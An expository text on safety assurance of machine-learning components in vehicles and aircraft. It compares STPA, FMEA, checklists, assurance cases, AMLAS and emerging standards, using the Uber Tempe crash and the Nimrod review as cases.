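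A controller can be a computer, a person or an organization. It sends commands to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and chooses the next command using a model of the current situation. Things can go wrong at any point in this loop, even if every part works as designed. The feedback may arrive too late, the model may be wrong, or two controllers may each leave a task to the other. The resulting hazards are called emergent because they arise from interactions among parts, people and surroundings.

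*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) divides STPA into four steps, which an analyst might have applied to the Uber vehicle as follows.

The first step is to define the losses that matter, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. For example, one loss is the death of a road user, and a hazard that could lead to it is the car approaching a person too fast to stop. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the car must always be able to stop or steer clear before it reaches anyone in its path.

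In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. Uber's driving system and the operator can both apply the brakes, and so could Volvo's system if Uber left it on. Supervisors control the operators through training and discipline, and get feedback from the in-car videos. The state can control the company through testing rules, but Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing with an operator on board.

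The third step takes each command and considers how it could be unsafe. For the command "apply the brakes", the analyst might write:

| Way in which the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The car does not brake hard because it can no longer prevent the collision |
| Incorrect | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Mistimed | The car brakes only after the one-second delay |
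| Stopped too early | The car releases the brakes because an object's classification has changed |

Hong and colleagues also check for commands that come in the wrong order or last too long.

The fourth step is to find out why each unsafe command might occur. The car might brake late because its model treats a moving person as stationary. The operator might brake late because she trusts the system, or because she has no signal that the car is delaying braking. An analyst who draws both loops can see that, during the delay, the design leaves braking to the operator while she may be leaving it to the car. With an immediate alert, she would know that the car was waiting to brake. The same step applies to the supervisors, who can't correct an inattentive operator if they rarely watch the videos. The analyst then adds safeguards and repeats the procedure, because new safeguards can introduce new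 hazards.

None of this proves that STPA would have prevented the crash, because the right questions are easy to ask with the accident report at hand. A fairer test would give different methods to people who don't know what caused the crash.

### Whether STPA finds more hazards

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared FTA, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven and gave them written instructions and design documents. The students applied the methods to three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the distinct software safety requirements that each method produced and measured how long each took.

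STPA produced more distinct requirements than FTA and FMEA but took longer. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. Random assignment makes it less likely that abler students explain the difference. But the extra time may account for part of STPA's lead, and the experiment counted requirements but did not measure how much danger each would remove. Experienced engineers might also get more out of the older methods than students do.

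Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study by Leveson and colleagues, who compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended practice for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, on the same wheel-braking system. STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process omitted, particularly ones involving software, human behavior and operations. DO-178C relies on a system safety process to supply complete requirements, so if the usual process misses such hazards, correct software will not make up for them. Leveson invented STPA, so the result would carry more weight if it came from independent researchers.

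By contrast, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods gave similar results for a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The study applied FMEA to the system and compared the results with an earlier STPA analysis.

The results may differ from the Stuttgart experiment's partly because of the kind of FMEA used. Sulaman and colleagues included a version for software, in which analysts look for interface errors, timing problems and security weaknesses as well as broken parts. One harmful effect they considered was that nobody alerts the driver. Such an analysis already overlaps with STPA. The STPA study also came first and had the same lead author, so its findings may have influenced the FMEA. Their comparison suggests that a broad and careful FMEA can find much of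 what STPA finds, but it doesn't refute the experiment, because it was a qualitative study of a single system.

None of these comparisons set out to study learned components, so the case for using STPA on such components rests mainly on its theory. STPA directs attention to feedback and human supervision, which were central to the Tempe crash. For a gap analysis, using one of these methods matters more than which one is used, because each gives the analyst hazards to compare with the clauses.

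Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labor-intensive and dependent on experts. This is the main practical objection to it, and it helps explain why few developers outside traditional safety-critical fields use it. They tried using a large language model, GPT-4o, to do much of the work of analyzing an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The hazards included sending hikers out in dangerous conditions, which a test of the model's answers alone might miss.

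The drop from 1,159 to 50 shows that the number of hazards depends on how finely analysts divide them. This is also a reason to be cautious about the counts in the Stuttgart experiment. Some entries on the list, such as the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, describe a missing safeguard more than a dangerous state. Analysts still have to decide which hazards deserve attention, and Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three.

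## When satisfying the list replaces judging the risk

Checklist compliance means working to complete a list of hazards or clauses without asking whether the system is dangerous. Any long list can lead to this, and a gap analysis encourages it, even among honest people, by giving each clause its own row.

### How a row loses its meaning

A clause usually has a purpose, such as finding functions that nobody asked for, and a visible product, such as a table of links between requirements and code. An assessor can easily check that the product exists, but checking that it serves the clause's purpose is much harder. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding safety engineering practice* that auditors can measure compliance with a standard's requirements but have no auditable way to measure whether a design follows the standard's intent. Over time, a row in the gap analysis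 therefore tends to become a request for a document.

Suppose the gap analysis for the car with the learned lane detector has a row that reads "training data shown to be representative". In this invented example, the team starts well. It lists the conditions the car will meet, counts the training images for each combination of light, weather and lane marking, and finds that only 40 of its 60,000 images show wet roads at night. Tests confirm that the detector often loses the lane in those conditions. The team collects more images, tests again, and warns the safety engineers that worn markings at dusk are still a weak spot, but it handles later releases differently.

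| Release | What the team does | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts images for each combination of conditions, tests the rare ones and reports weak spots | Whether the conditions match real roads |
| 2 | Fills in a template that requires 100 images per condition | Whether every count reaches 100 |
| 3 | Reuses the template for a country with different lane markings | Whether someone has completed and signed it |
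| 4 | Writes "see data report", which cites the company's data procedure | Whether the data report exists |

In release 2, 100 images of rain and 100 images taken at night satisfy the template, even if none shows rain at night. In release 3, the template has no line for the new country's markings. By release 4, having the report is nearly enough to pass. The table entry is "met" for all four releases. Each change had a sensible motive, since templates save time and an assessor with 200 rows can't investigate every one from scratch.

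The row's wording makes this easier. In statistics, a representative sample has the same proportions as the population it comes from. If orange construction lines appear in one in 10,000 frames, a representative set of 60,000 images contains about six images that show them. The team could honestly satisfy the row and still have far too few images of a dangerous situation.

Assessing the rows separately can also hide the chance that at least one is unsound. Suppose a table has 40 rows, and the evidence in each has a 98% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

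Rows can also depend on one another. One assessor accepts a lack of snow images because another row restricts the car to clear roads. The assessor of that row accepts that the driver will notice snow, because a third row provides a warning whenever the detector is unsure. But a detector trained on almost no snow images may be wrong with high confidence in snow, so the warning may never sound. Each of the three specialists has dealt with their own row, but nobody has checked whether the assumptions linking the rows hold.

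### Checks that cannot bring bad news

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity gives people unwarranted assurance. They use past accidents to describe its features and causes, and also see it in everyday safety work.

A little probability makes the idea more precise. Let p be the chance that the training data are adequate, as judged before any check. Let a be the chance that adequate data pass the check, and b the chance that inadequate data pass it. After a pass, the chance that the data are adequate is

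p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose p is 0.8. In release 1, the check is demanding, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, so a pass raises the chance to 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%. In release 4, almost any dataset passes, with a = 0.99 and b = 0.98, so the chance after a pass is 0.792 / 0.988, or 80%, about the same as before the check. A manager who reads "met" in both tables and is as confident about release 4 as about release 1 is misled.

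If a and b are equal, a pass provides no information. In a harmless example from the runway-sign study by Dmitriev and colleagues, the written requirements met some objectives automatically. Each of these adds as much to a count of satisfied objectives as one that took weeks of testing.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case for safety. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), fuel leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Poor design and later modifications, some dating from the 1960s, had created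 the danger.

The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base helped write it, and very few knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a slide presentation. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, yet the manufacturer handed the work over as complete.

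The summary that Parallel Project Training reprints also describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. This was a different failure from the one in release 4. The unfinished entries in the hazard list were a warning to anyone who read it closely, but they didn't prevent the sign-off. A better test would not have helped, because nobody had to act on the result.

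Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common shortcomings of military safety cases, and several apply equally to a table of clauses. Authors gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention, wrote to satisfy a rule, and set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. Auditors examined the process more than the content.

Similar complaints had come up years earlier in Lord Cullen's inquiry into a fatal train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. According to Haddon-Cave, a former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

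Safety cases are often proposed as the alternative to a list of clauses, but the Nimrod's safety case failed in much the same way, so the Nimrod doesn't support simply dropping the table. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for the crews and maintainers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They see a similar danger of "paper safety" in arguments about frontier AI.

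British regulators kept the method and tried to teach people its weaknesses. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, contains a checklist as well as a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) added an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings to its guide for inspectors.

The review explains one disaster in great detail, but it can't show how often safety paperwork fails, or how many fires better safety cases have prevented elsewhere. It was also written after the fatal hazard was known. Even so, it took no hindsight to see that the hazard log was unfinished, because 40% of its entries were still open on the day of the sign-off.

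### Research on safety paperwork

One explanation for empty paperwork is that documents serve purposes besides managing risk. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) introduces the term "enabling device" for a document that lets work start when, for example, a condition in a contract would otherwise block it. The document makes people believe they have dealt with a risk when they haven't. They gradually start to manage the document and lose sight of the risk.

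A row marked "does not apply" in a gap analysis may hold up a project. Once someone changes it to "applies if adapted" and attaches a document with a substitute clause, the work can continue, even if nobody has shown that the adaptation does any good. The paper by Hutchinson and colleagues is theoretical, so it describes how this could happen but doesn't measure how often.

Documents also protect people after something has gone wrong. *Artefacts of risk management*, an article in the London School of Economics' Risk&Regulation, raises the possibility that accountability "crowds out" performance. Staff would then keep a risk register mainly to show later that they acted responsibly, and pay less attention to the risks in it.

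Audits are supposed to catch such problems, but researchers have done comparatively little work on how well audits perform, as Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae note in *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024). Their paper examines what accident investigators mean when they blame poor audits. Bateman, of the safety magazine *Safeguard*, summarizes Hutchinson's research as finding that audits missed the weak signals of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Accident reports are a skewed sample of audits because they leave out the ones that prevented accidents.

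In a study of software for a British military aircraft, Osborne and colleagues looked for problems in the text of ARP 4754A, the aviation guidance on developing whole systems. Their ideal was that software safety requirements should address the ways software can contribute to hazards. They turned this into seven criteria, and ARP 4754A met only one, which calls for a description of the operating environment.

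They also looked for a clear description of the software and found eight kinds of document in the guidance that might contain it. The guidance names no activity that produces the two most obvious ones. One of these, the system description, appears as an input to validation, but the guidance doesn't state who writes it or when. An auditor can therefore ask for a document that no step of the process was designed to create, and someone may then write it just for the auditor.

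This part of the work compares one text with another, so it doesn't show what the engineers did. Osborne and colleagues accept that a company's own procedures might fill the gaps.

The evidence that there is too much paperwork is weaker. RMIT's paper *Decluttering Safety* reports that construction employed 9% of Australia's workers in 2023 but had 23% of work-related deaths, despite extensive safety management systems. It cites this as a sign of fundamental problems with those systems. But construction is dangerous work, and the share of deaths might have been higher without the paperwork. A better test would compare sites that had removed some of their procedures with similar sites that hadn't.

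Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional systems: an old aircraft, railways, building sites and ordinary software. It plausibly applies to teams that assure machine learning too, but that is an inference. The Tempe crash offers some support. Uber's phone rule and in-car cameras would both have counted as present on a list of safeguards, although supervisors rarely watched the videos.

Learned components could make the problem worse. Engineers agree less about what counts as good evidence for them, so an assessor has less reason to reject a tidy report, and retraining the model can make the report outdated. But some evidence is easier to check. An assessor with access to the model and a fresh set of images can test the lane detector in an afternoon, whereas the Nimrod's auditors could not rerun 30 years of maintenance.

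### Where lists work well

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 short items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges before the patient leaves the operating room. Everyone on the team knows these steps, but tired people forget them. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital with its own earlier results, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

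A later study, published by Urbach and colleagues in 2014, found no clear drop in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted surgical checklists. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some hospitals may already have been doing the steps, and others may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the list was meant to start.

Machine learning has steps of this kind too. Developers can forget to check that no test image also appears in the training set, or that the model they tested is the one they delivered. A yes-or-no row suits these questions because the answer is a fact and the remedy is obvious. "Training data shown to be representative" requires a judgment about which roads matter and how much error is tolerable, even though it looks similar in a table. Osborne and colleagues make the related point that when companies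 introduce a checklist to make engineers follow a procedure, better compliance won't help if the procedure itself is wrong.

Clauses can also give assessors power over developers. Graydon and Holloway describe a view in which an assessor can refuse to certify a system until the developer adopts a safer design, and vague clauses do little harm because the assessor relies on their own judgment. Some participants at their workshop thought that the best teams would build acceptably safe software even without a standard. If so, this power matters most with weaker teams, which may also be most tempted to just fill in forms.

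But it only works if the assessor can tell whether a system is safe, or whether another design would be safer. Kelly (2011) points out in *Safety Cases* that developers know more about their products than regulators do. The difference may be especially large for a learned component, if the developer holds the training data, the failed experiments and the computers needed to repeat them. An assessor without access to these has little basis for demanding a better model, though they can still demand another document.

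### What makes empty compliance more or less likely

Developers are more likely to satisfy the list instead of judging the risk when a table that began as research becomes a form they submit. The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE used a gap analysis to find out where aviation standards fail, so every "does not apply" was a useful result, but the same entry is an obstacle for a company that wants approval for a product.

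The form of each row also matters. The next table shows a way to write the row from the lane-detector example that makes an honest answer more useful and an empty one easier to spot. The threshold in the table is invented.

| Part of the row | Easy to fill in | Harder to fill in emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the training data representative? | In which conditions does the detector lose the lane too often? |
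| Failure | Undefined | More than 1 frame in 1,000 in any listed condition, fixed before testing |
| Evidence | A data report | Test results, and a model that the assessor can test on new images |
| Expiry | None | Any retraining, new camera or new country |
| Unresolved result | Goes into an appendix | Blocks release until a named engineer restricts the car's use or accepts the risk in writing |

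The last line addresses the Nimrod failure. Rows like this take much longer to complete, so a team can't write 200 of them with care. It would have to rank the clauses by the harm that could result if their evidence were wrong, and leave the simple checks as they are. A total such as "180 of 200 met" would not show that ranking.

Someone must also be responsible for the whole system, including the links between rows. In his 2013 speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said many of the Nimrod review's 84 recommendations were about clarifying responsibility and simplifying processes. For the car, one engineer could be responsible for following the argument about snow from the data to the driver's warning, and have the authority to stop the release.

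The engineer in charge needs to hear about problems. In *A Silent Safety Program*, Goodin quotes the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia on how the US Navy's nuclear reactor program encourages people to voice minority opinions and report bad news. The program's leaders insist that when nobody disagrees, management must do the critical examination itself. A gap analysis could apply the same rule by recording who disagreed with each important verdict and why. If 200 verdicts draw no objections, the engineer should pick some that would be most dangerous if wrong and try to disprove them.

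## Methods that start from properties, hazards or arguments

Even a well-written clause table takes its rows from an old standard. Some methods start instead from properties that any acceptable product should have. Others start from the system's hazards and build an argument that the developers have controlled them.

### Three properties for any product

In December 2015 the FAA invited experts to a workshop on reducing the objectives in existing standards to a small general set. The group that grew out of it settled on three, called the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the exact wording, which amounts to this:

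- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including everything that regulations and the safety assessment demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

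An applicant needs that record, a safety assessment with defined failure conditions, a description of the operating conditions, an assurance level and the finished product. The applicant uses these to argue that the product has all three properties. The definitions don't mention source code, so a neural network doesn't fail just because nobody can trace its weights. Innocuity is still hard to show for a network, because nobody can say which of its weights are needed to meet the record. Developers would have to show that the network as a whole, or the system around it, keeps unwanted behavior harmless.

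Although the group wanted to get away from long lists, it spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write another one, a list of criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in a European research project exposed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead.

Holloway concedes that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should still be refused approval, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Intent covers everything the stakeholders need, so a defender can answer almost any example by saying that the record was incomplete. The difficulty then lies in showing Intent, where an applicant may assume, without justification, that stakeholders know enough to express what they need and that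 the safety assessment lies outside the properties. The first assumption is doubtful for a function that nobody can fully specify, such as pedestrian detection. The second means that a hazard the assessment overlooks may never reach the record.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, list 14 case studies, five of them on learned systems. In one, a neural network monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. Daw and Holloway see this as evidence that the properties expose gaps well. That is fair, but they do not report that an authority approved any of the five learned systems. Paul, Prince and colleagues, who also worked on the battery monitor, have since tried a much harder case for the FAA, a Level A function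 that aligns an aircraft with the runway. Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), uses arguments from stated premises to find and reduce the risks.

The main drawback of the Overarching Properties is that approval is less predictable. Under DO-178C, an applicant and an authority negotiate how to meet fixed objectives. Daw and Holloway explain that under the Overarching Properties they must also negotiate what the objectives should be. Someone at the authority then has to judge the argument. Holloway says this takes training and isn't always straightforward even for experienced people. Companies that prefer DO-178C can keep using it, because the group intends the properties as a second route to approval.

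### Reasons recovered from the old standards

The European regulator EASA preferred to derive general criteria from the existing standards. In June 2019 it set up a task force with the FAA to extract the main ideas of DO-178C and of DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware. The result is known as the abstraction layer, and its 20 criteria appear in EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023).

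For each process in the old standards, the task force wrote down what people do, what this achieves and why they do it. The result became a criterion, and the reason became its rationale. For example, one criterion requires a team to establish and record a complete, correct and detailed understanding of what the software or hardware should do. The rationale is that this reduces the risk of unintended functions and of mismatches with the rest of the system, and gives designers and testers something to work from. More detailed items follow, each marked with the assurance levels it applies to.

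DO-178C lacks such written reasons. The task force gave reasons even for the levels, on which the DO-178C committee had agreed least. It distinguished five types of development error, and separated measures that directly affect how a product behaves from measures that only add confidence. But it wrote these reasons long after the clauses were written, and Holloway and Graydon doubted that anyone could reliably recover the original reasons, so the rationales may differ from what the original committees had in mind. This matters less for judging a substitute, because a developer mainly needs to know what regulators now expect the substitute to achieve.

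The method takes another public standard and lists the criteria that the standard meets, partly meets or misses. The first trial used ISO 26262. Somebody has to compensate for any gaps before developers can use the standard for safety-related aircraft equipment. This is still a gap analysis, but its baseline is shorter and better explained. According to EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024), the intended users are standards bodies and industry groups. The report advises authorities not to use the method to certify individual products, because the results might be inconsistent.

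The abstraction layer is of limited help for learned systems because it explicitly excludes machine learning and depends on requirements that specify the intended functions. At Levels A to C, the requirements are also expected to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from them, a step that machine learning does not have. Building up from successful standards preserves their assumptions about how people make software along with the experience behind them.

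### Properties chosen for machine learning

In 2021, Delseny and colleagues of the French group DEEL identified eight properties that a learned system should have before certification. The questions in the table apply their definitions to a pedestrian detector.

| Property | Question about the detector |
|---|---|
| Auditability | Can an outsider examine how the team built and checked it? |
| Data quality | Are the images free of defects, and do they have the features the team wants? |
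| Explainability | Can people understand why it missed someone? |
| Maintainability | Can the team improve it at night without breaking requirements it already meets by day? |
| Resilience | Does the system keep working after a fault or error? |
| Robustness | Does it cope with unfamiliar scenes, and treat similar images alike? |
| Specifiability | Can anyone completely describe what it must recognize? |
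| Verifiability | Can the team find out whether it meets its requirements? |

A clause table based on DO-178C would contain few of the questions about data and unfamiliar scenes. But Delseny and colleagues call their properties, taken together, "necessary (but not sufficient)". They also admit that it is difficult to prove that a chosen set of properties covers everything certification should achieve. In 2021 they saw no clear consensus on an acceptable set.

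Part of this difficulty comes from how they made the list. They first tried to trace each engineering choice, such as the method for setting a network's initial weights, to its effect on the safety of the whole system. Training was too complex and opaque for that, so they traced the choices to the eight properties instead. The properties are therefore proxies for safety. It is plausible that a system with a more explainable detector will hit fewer people, but the list does not establish this.

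The group also looked for conventional technology already used in aircraft that raises similar problems, such as the Kalman filter, a statistical method that estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Its results depend heavily on data, so correct code alone doesn't make it trustworthy. Aviation has a standard for that one function, and it recommends specific tests based on detailed models of satellite errors, gravity and the upper atmosphere. Machine learning would need a new standard for every learned function, and nobody has a comparable model of how pedestrians look on which to base such tests.

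Another approach was to begin with techniques that have a useful property and ask where engineers could use them. A decision tree, for example, is easy to explain because it reaches its answer through a series of readable decisions. Reluplex, a tool that proves statements about neural networks, has handled networks with eight layers and 300 neurons each. Researchers used it on a network that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions and proved, for instance, that the network gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. In this approach the engineer adapts the design to what people can prove, whereas a clause-by-clause analyst takes the network as given and looks for a substitute clause. The approach works for altitudes and distances, which a formula can express, but not for a property such as "is a pedestrian", which a formula can't.

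Most of the eight definitions also lack a pass threshold. Several begin with "the extent to which" without specifying what extent is enough. Daw and Holloway raise a related objection to means of compliance that rely directly on robustness, generalization or explainability. Specifying how robust a detector must be belongs to Intent, and testing whether it meets that requirement belongs to Correctness. Innocuity covers the remaining task, which is to argue that the system stays safe when it meets something outside the tested range.

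### From a hazard to a requirement

An assurance case links evidence to the claims it supports. It starts with a main claim, such as "the detector satisfies its safety requirements at the crossings where the car will operate". The author divides this claim into smaller ones until test results, analyses or reviews can support each of them. The author also gives an argument for why the smaller claims are enough, and states what they assume. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, so that a reviewer can challenge any single link.

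*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method takes the system's safety requirements as input, so somebody must already have analyzed the hazards, with STPA or another technique. It has six stages and 17 activities, and the team ends each stage by writing that stage's part of the argument.

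| Stage | What the team produces besides the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data, and datasets checked against them |
| 4. Model learning | A trained model and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Model verification | Evidence on whether the model meets its safety requirements |
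| 6. Deployment | The model integrated into the system, with test results |

**Scoping.** For a car approaching a crossing, the example requirement is that the component identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 meters away. This would apply equally to a hand-written program. It also has a purpose that anyone can check. Suppose the car needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v, in meters per second, is

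d = v + v² / (2 × 7)

The stopping distance is about 26 meters at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), so 50 meters leaves a good margin. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s) it is about 78 meters, and 50 meters is too short. The requirement is adequate only up to about 45 mph. An analyst who derives the figure from the hazard learns that it depends on the speed limit, which testing against the written 50 meters would not reveal.

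The team also considers what surrounds the component. If a conventional radar system can also detect pedestrians, the camera may not need to perform as well. If a person supervises, the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

**Safety requirements.** The team next turns the component's task into requirements that engineers can measure in the model's output. In the published example, the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person.

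This requirement is not enough on its own, because it limits only the boxes that the detector draws. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy it, and so would one that drew a tiny box around each person's shoe. The team also needs limits on missed pedestrians and on boxes that are too small. A reviewer should notice the problem during a separate activity in this stage, which validates the model's requirements against the component's requirements, the system's design and its surroundings.

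**Data management.** The team specifies what the data must contain, such as people of different heights at wet and dry crossings. It then prepares separate datasets for development, the developers' own tests and verification, and checks them against the specification.

**Model learning.** Developers train the model and adjust it after their own tests, so those scores become too optimistic, as with the runway-sign network.

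In **model verification**, the team tests the model on data kept back from development. If the detector fails in some conditions, the team may have to return to the training, the data or even the requirements. The next version then needs fresh verification data, because reusing the old data would again make the results too optimistic.

**Deployment.** A good model can still fail in the car if, for example, the camera delivers images in a different format or the computer is too slow. The team therefore integrates the model and tests it as part of the system.

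AMLAS fixes two weaknesses of a clause table by tracing each requirement for the model to a hazard and giving a reason for collecting each piece of evidence. But the method relies on somebody else's hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues include in the argument an explicit assumption that the component's safety requirements are correct, and leave its justification to the safety case for the whole system. If the hazard analysis omits people who cross the road away from the crossing, a team could complete all 17 activities without considering them. The guidance also focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples. A team could still work through the activities as mechanically as it would a list of clauses.

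### Arguments and prescribed objectives compared

Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York compared the two traditions in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013). They described how a developer could gain confidence in the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, first with an assurance case and then under prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the approaches complement each other. Even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard needs an argument to explain how the evidence supports the safety of the particular system, because the standard's objectives don't supply one.

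The conclusion about arguments fits what Holloway and Graydon later found in DO-178C, where much of the argument is simply an assertion that the listed objectives are enough. It is less clear how much the comparison shows about safety, because it is a reasoned study of one system and doesn't measure whether either approach leaves fewer dangerous faults. Its authors were also already prominent supporters of assurance cases, though to their credit they still found a role for prescription.

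Prescribed objectives also let a company estimate the cost of meeting them before it starts, and they let an assessor notice at once that a test report is missing. Someone who writes an argument from scratch has to work out that a test report is needed.

### A pedestrian detector under three methods

Suppose children sometimes step out from behind parked cars, and the detector recognizes them only when the car is 20 meters away. Three analysts examine the detector before anyone knows this. One uses the tables in ISO 26262, another uses the eight DEEL properties, and the third uses an assurance case that starts from the hazard of the car hitting someone.

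| Starting point | Questions the analyst would ask | Would they lead to the hidden child? |
|---|---|---|
| Clause table | Does a test cover each written requirement? Do the rules for source code apply? How does the network behave if an engineer damages part of it? | Only if a requirement mentions partly hidden people |
| Property list | Do the images include partly hidden people? Does the detector still recognize someone whose legs are covered? | Probably, under data quality and robustness |
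| Assurance case | How far away must the car notice a person, at what speed, and what happens if it can't? | Yes, if the hazard analysis includes people who appear late |

The property list is useful for finding the problem but gives little help in judging it. Its user would probably recommend more images of partly hidden children. The analyst who writes the assurance case can compare 20 meters with the 26 that the car needs to stop from 30 mph, and see that it would not stop in time. More training may help if part of the child is visible. If the parked car hides the child completely, no detector that relies on that camera can help, and the car has to slow down. By the formula above, it can stop within 20 meters from just under 25 mph. The remedy is then a new requirement for the software that chooses the speed, which is outside the component that all three analysts set out to examine.

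The clause table can help catch problems that an assurance argument overlooks. ISO 26262 lists tests of resource use, which might show that the detector needs an extra half second when the street is crowded. At 30 mph the car covers another 6.7 meters in that time. Someone writing an argument about what the detector can recognize could easily forget how long it takes. A sensible team would therefore build the assurance case first, then check whether each clause and property suggests a way the argument could be wrong. A clause is useful for this check even if the detector can't satisfy it.

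### What the committees wrote for cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A publicly available specification (PAS) is easier to approve than a full standard and is initially valid for three years. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which remain in force. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, verify it, plan how to monitor it on the road, and write an assurance argument based on this work.

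The order of work in ISO/PAS 8800 is closer to that of AMLAS than to the technique tables of ISO 26262. Its main text is organized around the life of an AI system, and a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning is now supporting material in an annex. The ISO 26262 clauses still govern the conventional parts of the vehicle.

### What the committees wrote for aircraft

Aviation's counterpart, ED-324/ARP6983, keeps more of the old form. Like DO-178C, its drafts are built from objectives that vary with the assurance level. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 still requires a system-level hazard assessment, and the outcome determines whether a developer may use the standard.

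The committee added a layer between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. The layer centers on the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the processing of their data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee drew on the DEEL white paper, AMLAS and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. New processes cover the constituent's requirements, the data, and the training and verification of the model. Developers then implement the model under DO-178C or DO-254, which stay unchanged.

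So the committee has mostly avoided applying the clauses that fail for learned components. DO-178C still governs the code that runs the network, where traceability is easy, and new objectives govern the steps in which the network acquires its behavior. Moving the trained network onto the aircraft needs special care, because training usually takes place on more powerful computers than the aircraft carries, and the installed network may behave slightly differently from the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't check for this by examining single pieces of software or hardware, and have to compare the models once the network is part of the larger system.

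The committee has taken longer than planned to reach agreement. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee still hoped to publish in June 2026, but has since moved the target to the end of that year. The first issue excludes human factors and information security, which the committee is addressing in separate documents. It therefore does not cover, for example, whether pilots will keep looking out of the window when a system reads signs to them.

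The committee's slides also state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This holds only if the thresholds separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Both detectors described earlier would pass a single threshold of 99%, including the one that always misses people pushing bicycles.

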